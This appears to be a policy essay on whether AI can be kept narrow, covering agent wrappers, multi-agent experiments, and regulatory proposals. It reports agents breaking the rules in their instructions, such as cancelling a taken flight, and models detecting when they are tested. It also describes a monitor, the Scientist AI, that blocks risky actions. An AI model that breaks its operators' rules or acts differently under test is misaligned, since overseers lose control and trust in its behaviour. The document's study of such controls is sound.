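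In March 2023, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop. GPT-4 by itself answered one message at a time. AutoGPT gave it the user's goal, saved notes from earlier steps, fed it the result of each action, and let it search the web and work with files. By default the user had to approve each action, but a "continuous mode" removed that step. Similar programs, such as BabyAGI, soon followed.

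This was close to the "master" program that Tallinn had described in 2011, and it required no change to GPT-4. But these agents often repeated steps, lost track of the goal or ran up bills without finishing anything. The wrapper was enough to turn a tool into an agent, but useful agents required better models, including some that developers trained on long tasks.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) takes the idea much further, arguing that artificial general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. In the paper's example of producing a financial report, one agent finds news and company filings, another extracts figures such as revenue, and a third writes code to analyse trends. An orchestrator assigns these jobs and combines the results into a report that no agent in the group could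 produce alone.

Tomašev and colleagues give an economic reason to expect connected narrow systems to turn into an agent. The best general model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses will use cheaper specialists and need software to direct work among them. Shared standards that let agents find and call one another would make this easier. The change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduces a better orchestrator. They also think it could happen without a central orchestrator, if agents buy skills from one another, and that people could do narrow jobs within a system that sets the objectives.

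One danger is that connected narrow systems could become an agent without anyone noticing. Developers test single models, but a patchwork of systems has no single developer and may have no clear starting date. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems their members can't, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

The paper presents this as a hypothesis, and its financial example shows only that a group can have a broader skill than its members, which is true of any production line. To be generally intelligent, such a group would have to handle new tasks across many fields, and as in Drexler's services model, much of that ability would have to come from the orchestrator. Today's orchestrators are usually general models, which makes a patchwork of purely narrow systems less likely.

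*From AGI to ASI* (2026) extends the idea to groups of generally intelligent agents, which might surpass their members as companies surpass individual people. It attributes the success of human organisations mainly to doing work in parallel and combining different specialities. A thousand copies of one model can work in parallel but have few different specialities to combine. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research finding that effective groups of agents act as cohesive units with shared objectives and complementary skills. If that is generally true, the groups that perform best will also look most like single agents, and Drexler's competing services will have to give up some performance to stay separate.

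### When dividing the work helps

Experiments suggest that teams of agents often do worse than one agent with the same computing budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some teams the agents worked separately, in others they exchanged messages, and in others an orchestrator directed them.

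| Kind of task | Success rate of a single agent | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Computer administration and similar tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
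| Making objects in the game *Minecraft* | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The changes are relative, so the best teams raised success at financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%. Across all tasks and types of team, the average change was −0.3%.

In financial analysis, one agent can read about regulation while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and an orchestrator can combine their findings. In *Minecraft*, however, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, put the stone in place and made the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and had another check the supplies, which everyone could already see, so only the third agent's work was necessary.

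Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks. Better models should therefore make teams unnecessary for many of today's tasks, though people will probably use those models for harder tasks too. The models in the experiment are now several generations old, and two of the six tests used only 20 problems each.

Orchestrators helped to contain mistakes. Errors grew by an estimated 17.2 times when agents worked separately and 4.4 times when an orchestrator checked their work, based on the agents' logs. These figures measure extra work caused by poor coordination, and the effect on outcomes was much smaller. Teams failed at tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

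Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain mathematically why dividing the work can hurt. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, C everything one agent has read and worked out, and M the message it passes to another agent. Since M comes entirely from C, it can't contain more information about the answer:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. An agent that keeps everything in view therefore has at least as good a chance of being right, provided it uses all of it well.

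The test questions required several facts in a row, such as a film's director, then the director's birthplace, then that town's population. When both were allowed the same amount of reasoning, single agents matched or beat teams, except when the limit was too low for useful reasoning. But when a single agent has trouble with a long or cluttered text, a team that filters the material first can match it.

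The inequality applies when agents divide up information that one agent could have read. It doesn't apply to the fan shop, where the forecasting service's message can add information from weather records the orchestrator has never seen. These experiments are therefore evidence against splitting one general model into several copies for step-by-step work, but much weaker evidence against connecting systems that have different data or abilities.

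Lower cost can also be a reason to combine models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, Anthropic recommends using its expensive model to plan the work and cheaper ones to carry it out. On a test of web research, this gave 96% of the expensive model's performance at 46% of its cost. Anthropic also suggests the opposite arrangement, in which the cheaper, less capable model is the agent and uses the expensive one as a tool, calling it for advice about once per task. On a programming test, that gave about 92% of the performance at 63% of the cost.

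### Long chains of steps

Small error rates add up in a chain of connected systems, as they do for a single agent on a long task. Suppose the fan shop buys from ten wholesalers, and each purchase takes five steps, from requesting a quote to recording the payment. If each of the 50 steps succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that they all succeed is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

The whole job therefore fails about four times in ten. The shop can lower this failure rate by checking each step and repeating any that fail. It can also have a model do each step several times and take a vote.

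Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a form of voting that continues until one answer is k votes ahead. If each attempt is right with probability p, and all the wrong attempts give the same answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

With p = 0.99, the chance of finishing without a mistake changes as follows.

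| Method | 50 steps | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 61% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| Checks that catch 90% of mistakes, then another attempt | 95% | 36% | Practically zero |
| Voting until one answer is 3 ahead | Over 99.9% | 99.9% | 36% |
| Voting until one answer is 4 ahead | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99% |

Meyerson and colleagues tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model, for one move at a time. The software threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong. The system completed the puzzle without an error, although one move took 18 rounds of voting.

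This result supports Drexler's approach, because a million connected steps produced nothing like an agent. Each call to the model saw only the method, the previous move and the current position of the discs, and an ordinary program counted the votes. But the researchers had supplied the method and divided the task into steps in advance. Voting also works only if the model's mistakes are mostly independent, since a mistake it makes every time will win the vote.

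The fan shop can't plan every step in advance, because a wholesaler may confirm 18 fans instead of 80, or go out of business after taking the money. Voting can't fix either problem. The orchestrator has to detect it, cancel the order, find another wholesaler and change the remaining orders to match. An owner who wants all 50 steps to work therefore has good reason to let the orchestrator see every step and cancel or replace any of them without asking. An orchestrator with those powers and a profit target can also buy up the wholesaler's entire stock.

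## Whether rules could keep AI systems narrow

The owner of the fan shop broke no law by turning three narrow systems into an agent. This matters little for a fan shop, but several researchers want governments to stop people from doing the same with much more powerful AI. Their proposals restrict different things, and an inspector could check some of these limits far more easily than others.

### Avoiding a dangerous combination

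The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that AI is most dangerous when one system combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. In "Engineering the future", a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, he treats systems with only one of these properties as the least worrying, such as a program that bids in auctions, a small language model and AlphaGo. He would also allow carefully managed systems with two of the three. He calls all of these systems "Tool AI", even though the auction program acts by itself.

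Aguirre would mainly use liability to discourage systems that combine all three properties. A company with such a system would face strict liability, so it would have to pay for any harm the system caused, even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could collect the whole amount from any company responsible for the system. If a system lacked one of the properties, its makers could claim the ordinary rule, under which a company pays only if it was at fault. Aguirre expects companies facing these risks to hold off on the most powerful systems until they can make them trustworthy.

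As a backstop, he proposes a cap on the computation that goes into a model, starting at 10^27 arithmetic operations. He acknowledges that better methods would weaken the cap. He cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, after five years the same cap would allow the equivalent of about 98 times as much computation, so regulators would have to keep lowering it.

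The main objection is that a customer can supply the missing property. Suppose a developer sells a capable general model that only answers questions, and a customer connects it to a bank account with instructions to increase sales. The system now has all three properties, though nobody has changed the model. If only the customer is liable, the developer has little reason to prevent this, but if the developer is liable too, selling a passive model gives it much less protection than Aguirre intends. Companies also sell coding agents that combine broad ability with considerable autonomy, so a law might force existing products off the market, depending on where it set its thresholds.

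### Asking developers to prove control

Max Tegmark, another physicist and co-founder of the institute, made the case for tool AI in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), in response to people who wanted the United States and its allies to race China to general AI. He argued that whoever won would lose control of the result, leaving both sides worse off. He proposed that governments instead allow any AI tool that meets national safety standards, as they do with drugs and aircraft. Developers of general AI would have to supply failure rates like those for jet engines, which fail less than once in a million hours.

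Testing alone could hardly produce such a number. By the 3/n rule of thumb for testing agents, a developer would need three million hours without a failure, which would take one copy of the system about 342 years, or a thousand copies about four months. The result would also mean little if the system behaved differently in tests. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, reports that models can now often detect when they are being tested.

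Aguirre and Tegmark hope that mathematical proof could help. A developer might prove, for example, that a person can always shut a program down. Aguirre writes that developers can already prove simple properties of quite short programs, and that proof-writing AI could extend this to larger programs. A proof about the software around a model is much more plausible than a proof about everything the model might do.

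Tegmark defines tool AI as AI "that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". Driverless cars count as tools under this definition, and so would a general agent if its developer could prove it safe. His proposal is therefore mainly a rule against releasing AI that nobody can show to be controllable, and it would not necessarily keep AI narrow. That may be a good rule, but it leaves the hardest part, showing that a system can be controlled, to others.

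### An AI that only estimates

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a general system with no goals of its own. His "Scientist AI" would explain what it observes and estimate how likely statements are to be true, but like Karnofsky's tool-AGI, it would not take actions.

The *Singapore Consensus* describes how a Scientist AI could guard an agent. Before the agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would violate any plausible reading of the safety rules. If the probability is too high, the action doesn't go ahead. Bengio and colleagues write that some versions could come with numerical limits on the error.

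The limit would have to be very strict for a busy agent. Suppose the guard blocks any action with more than a 0.1% chance of serious harm. An agent that took 10,000 actions a day, each just under the limit, could cause an average of about 10 serious harms a day. To keep the expected number below one a year, the limit would have to be about one in 3.65 million. The guard would then need to estimate the chances of extremely rare events accurately, and it would probably block many harmless actions.

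Bengio's proposal also needs a rule to back it up, because building a Scientist AI doesn't stop other people from building agents without one. A careless developer could even build an agent from the Scientist AI itself, using a loop like Tallinn's "master" program, so a system with no goals can be safe to consult but dangerous as a component.

### Preferring narrow tools in policing

A more modest proposal is to use narrow tools wherever they work. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) recommends that a police force build a narrow tool for a job if it has the data, methods and expertise, and otherwise record why it needs a general model. The paper also recommends pausing operational use of general models in policing until researchers have tested them on specific police tasks, with an independent regulator deciding when the evidence is good enough.

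Their reason is that people can measure how well narrow tools work. When a program decides whether two photographs show the same face, every test pair has a right answer, so a police force can count the program's errors and compare them across ethnic groups. A witness statement has no single right summary, and a summary can mislead by leaving something out even if every sentence in it is true. To notice the omission, an officer would have to read the whole statement, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

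Relins and Birks want the classification to follow "the model, not the wrapper". A program that only summarises burglary reports would still count as general AI if a general model writes the summaries. So would a long chain of programs if a general model performs any one step. Otherwise, a supplier could put a general model behind a simple form and call it narrow.

But the rule also covers some well-tested products. Most of the new translation systems that compete with general models are general language models with extra training. A police force that avoided them might end up with an older translator that makes more mistakes. A better rule might depend on whether anyone has measured the finished system's errors on the task, whatever kind of model it uses. Relins and Birks would reply that such measurements don't carry over when the supplier updates the model. That is a fair point, but the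 force could keep the old version until it had tested the new one.

They also accept that a narrow tool will often be unavailable, because the data don't exist, the task is too new or development would cost too much. General models are most attractive for those jobs, so the preference for narrow tools may have the least effect there.

### Three ways to make a system narrow

The *Singapore Consensus*, by Bengio and colleagues, treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as properties that developers can limit separately. They can limit autonomy by confining an agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't affect anything important. They can limit generality by removing a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects, and intelligence by using a weaker model for easy jobs, which also saves money. The paper presents these methods as research directions and warns that they aren't always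 reliable or competitive in practice.

For generality, a great deal depends on how the system became narrow.

| How the system became narrow | What an inspector can check | How someone could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers trained it on one domain | Its training records, and what it accepts and produces | Train a new system |
| Developers removed knowledge from a general model | Its test scores on that subject, before and after attempts to restore the knowledge | Train it on the missing material |
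| A company gave a general model instructions | The instructions, and records of what the model did | Change the instructions or trick the model |

The first kind is the easiest to verify. DeepMind's hurricane model takes in measurements of the atmosphere and produces forecasts. Nobody can use it to write a contract, and an inspector can see that without knowing how it works inside.

Removing knowledge is harder to verify because a model that fails a test on a subject may still be able to relearn it quickly. "Machine unlearning" tries to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it. Bengio and colleagues report that even the best methods resist only several hundred steps of further training aimed at recovering the knowledge. Leaving material out of the training data works better. In one experiment, filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant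 to relearning as the methods that developers use after the main training. The model could still do all its other tasks, so removing one subject makes a model safer but not narrow.

Instructions are the weakest of the three. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested agents for jobs such as airline customer service. When the rules appeared only in the instructions, agents broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks. One airline agent could cancel a flight that the passenger had already taken, although its instructions prohibited this. Newer models did better, but when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o on one test, agents still broke the rules in 20% of runs.

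Ordinary software can enforce many of these rules instead. The booking system can check the departure time and block the cancellation, whatever the model outputs. Hong and colleagues found that software could enforce 74% of the rules they examined, and that 95% of those needed only simple checks. The agents completed at least as many tasks as before, perhaps because they tried something else when an action was blocked.

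The checks worked because the job was limited. Hong and colleagues also reviewed 80 sets of safety tests for agents and found that 85% contained no rule precise enough to verify. The other 15% were all for agents with a fixed range of tasks. An inspector can list what an airline agent must never do, but nobody can write a complete list for an agent that does whatever its user asks. The airline's checks also limit only what the model can do through the booking system, and the company that owns the system can remove them in an afternoon.

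### What filtering removed from Kimi

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to make a general model worse at one dangerous task. It removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and reinforcement learning exercises, but kept general programming. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

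The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model kept most of its ability. The Next Web put the previous model's score at 33%. The new model would have gained 57.5 points over its predecessor without filtering and still gained 48 with it, so filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement. The true effect could be larger, since a test on which a model scores 90.5% may not contain enough hard problems to show the full difference.

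This is probably because hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming skill. A programmer who can find a flaw in order to fix it has done much of the work of exploiting it. Knowledge about biological hazards may be easier to remove because more of it consists of specific facts in specific documents. If so, regulators could get good results by requiring developers to filter out some subjects, but filtering would do much less to limit abilities that come from a model's general skill.

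Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing a downloadable model that pushed hacking ability beyond what already existed. It wasn't trying to make Kimi narrow. The company planned to publish the model's weights by 4 November. Once a model's weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can train it on the material missing from its original training, and the developer can't recall the copies.

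### When a penalty deters a company

Even a rule that inspectors can check will fail if breaking it pays. Let G be what a company gains by breaking the rule, p the chance that someone catches it, and F the penalty. If the company cares only about its average profit, it will obey when

p × F > G.

If a company would gain $30 million by breaking a rule and has a 30% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $100 million to deter it. This assumes the company keeps its gain even when caught. If the regulator also takes back the $30 million, a fine of just over $70 million is enough.

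| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter a gain of $30 million |
|---|---|
| 90% | $33 million |
| 30% | $100 million |
| 10% | $300 million |
| 1% | $3 billion |

The chance of detecting a violation depends on what the rule restricts. Training a very large general model takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so a company would have trouble hiding it. Changing a setting so that an existing model no longer needs approval to act leaves no sign outside the company. A limit on large training runs might therefore belong near the top of the table, and a limit on autonomy near the bottom unless inspectors can read companies' internal records.

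Liability has a similar weakness when it is the only penalty. A company pays only if its system causes harm and somebody traces the harm back to the company. If an unsafe agent has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and investigators would identify the company half the time, the company has only a 1% chance of having to pay. Damages would have to exceed $3 billion to outweigh a gain of $30 million. A small company couldn't pay that much, and raising damages beyond what it could pay wouldn't deter it any further. Lawmakers could require such companies to buy insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect them before anything went wrong.

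Besides fining a company, a regulator can withdraw its licence or order it to stop, and Aguirre would let judges halt training that endangers the public. An early order also reduces G, because the company loses the product before earning much from it.

### When no court can impose it

No court can force a government to pay a penalty for breaking an agreement with another government. Other countries have to penalize it themselves, by cutting off trade or chips, or by resuming their own development. These measures also hurt the countries that impose them, so a government may doubt that its rivals would follow through. G is also much larger, because it includes the whole economic gain from agents and possibly a military advantage that no fine could offset.

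Tegmark thinks the United States and China would restrain themselves anyway, as each already regulates drugs for its own benefit. Whether they would depends on how likely they think they are to lose control of the AI they build. Suppose a country would gain 10 from building it successfully and lose 100 if it lost control. If q is the chance of losing control, building it is worthwhile when

(1 − q) × 10 > q × 100,

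which means when q is below about 9%. Tegmark believes the chance is far higher, so for him restraint is plainly in each country's interest. A government that put it at 5% would go ahead.

Fear of a rival makes restraint harder. If the country expects its rival to build the system anyway, and would lose 20 by coming second, then building is worthwhile as long as q is below about 27%. This calculation leaves out the harm the country would suffer if the rival lost control. Drug standards don't have this problem, because a country with strict rules for medicine loses little when its neighbour has lax ones.

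Two governments that both prefer restraint therefore each need a way to check that the other is keeping its word. Bengio and colleagues think hardware could help. A chip could produce a signed record of who is running a program, where, and how much computation it uses, without revealing the program. Aguirre describes how to confirm a chip's location by timing its replies. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if a signal reaches the chip and the reply returns within two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 km away.

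Engineers still have to make these methods efficient and install them in existing data centres. Even if they succeed, a record of computation would reveal a large training run but not whether the finished model waits for human approval before acting. Two rival states could therefore more plausibly agree to limit the size of general models than how independently those models act.

### What the law limits now

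As of December 2026, no major law limits how general an AI model may be. The European Union's AI Act allows developers to build and sell general models, subject to certain duties. It sets stricter conditions for particular uses. Relins and Birks note that the Act treats law enforcement as high-risk and allows deployment there only if an assessment finds that the system meets the Act's requirements.

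Some laws restrict autonomy, but only for certain decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, such as refusing a loan, with exceptions that include the person's explicit consent. The rule applies to a simple scoring program as much as to a general model, and it does not cover an agent that writes code or buys electric fans.

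China's draft export controls of October 2026 would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that help find software flaws, according to the Indian Express. A general model could fall under them if it had one of these abilities, but not simply for being general.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals before the US Congress. Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Of the three properties, intelligence is the one this comes closest to limiting. As Transformer describes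 them, none of the proposals would cap generality or autonomy itself, and none has become law.

In the United States, a company that wants to sell diagnostic software generally has to state what the software is for and show regulators that it is safe and effective for that purpose. Permission to sell it for detecting breast cancer in mammograms doesn't cover selling it for finding tumours in brain scans. Regulators don't have to define general intelligence to apply this rule, because the company names the task.

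This approach limits what a system is used for but not what it can do. A company could seek approval for a general model that reads mammograms, and the model would still have its other abilities. The rules also depend on what the maker claims, so a chatbot sold as a general assistant usually falls outside them, even though millions of people ask it about their symptoms. Approving systems for one purpose at a time can protect patients and reward specialised products, but it wouldn't prevent anyone from building a general agent for the work that needs no approval.

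### Dangerous narrow systems

Rules that favour narrow AI could also give dangerous narrow systems too much freedom. Programs that design proteins, for example, can help scientists find new medicines, but they could also help someone design a toxin. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that such programs could redesign known toxins so that DNA suppliers' software for screening orders often missed them. The researchers worked with suppliers to correct the software, which then caught most, but not all, of the redesigned toxins.

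A protein-design program has little autonomy and almost no generality, so under Aguirre's proposal it could qualify for lighter liability than a general office assistant that is much less useful to a terrorist. Aguirre warns that a tool isn't automatically safe, comparing it to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. He would also strictly limit which powerful systems developers can release for anyone to modify, but that separate rule depends on what a system can be used for rather than how many tasks it can do.

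Relins and Birks acknowledge a similar problem in policing, where narrow systems have a poor record. Facial recognition has been less accurate for some groups, and programs that predict crime have learned from biased police data. Researchers could measure these faults because the tasks were narrow, but they often did so only after police forces had started using the systems.

For biological design, the most useful controls may have little to do with the AI. Bengio and colleagues recommend worldwide screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A supplier that refuses to make a dangerous sequence stops the customer whether a narrow program, a general agent or a person designed it.
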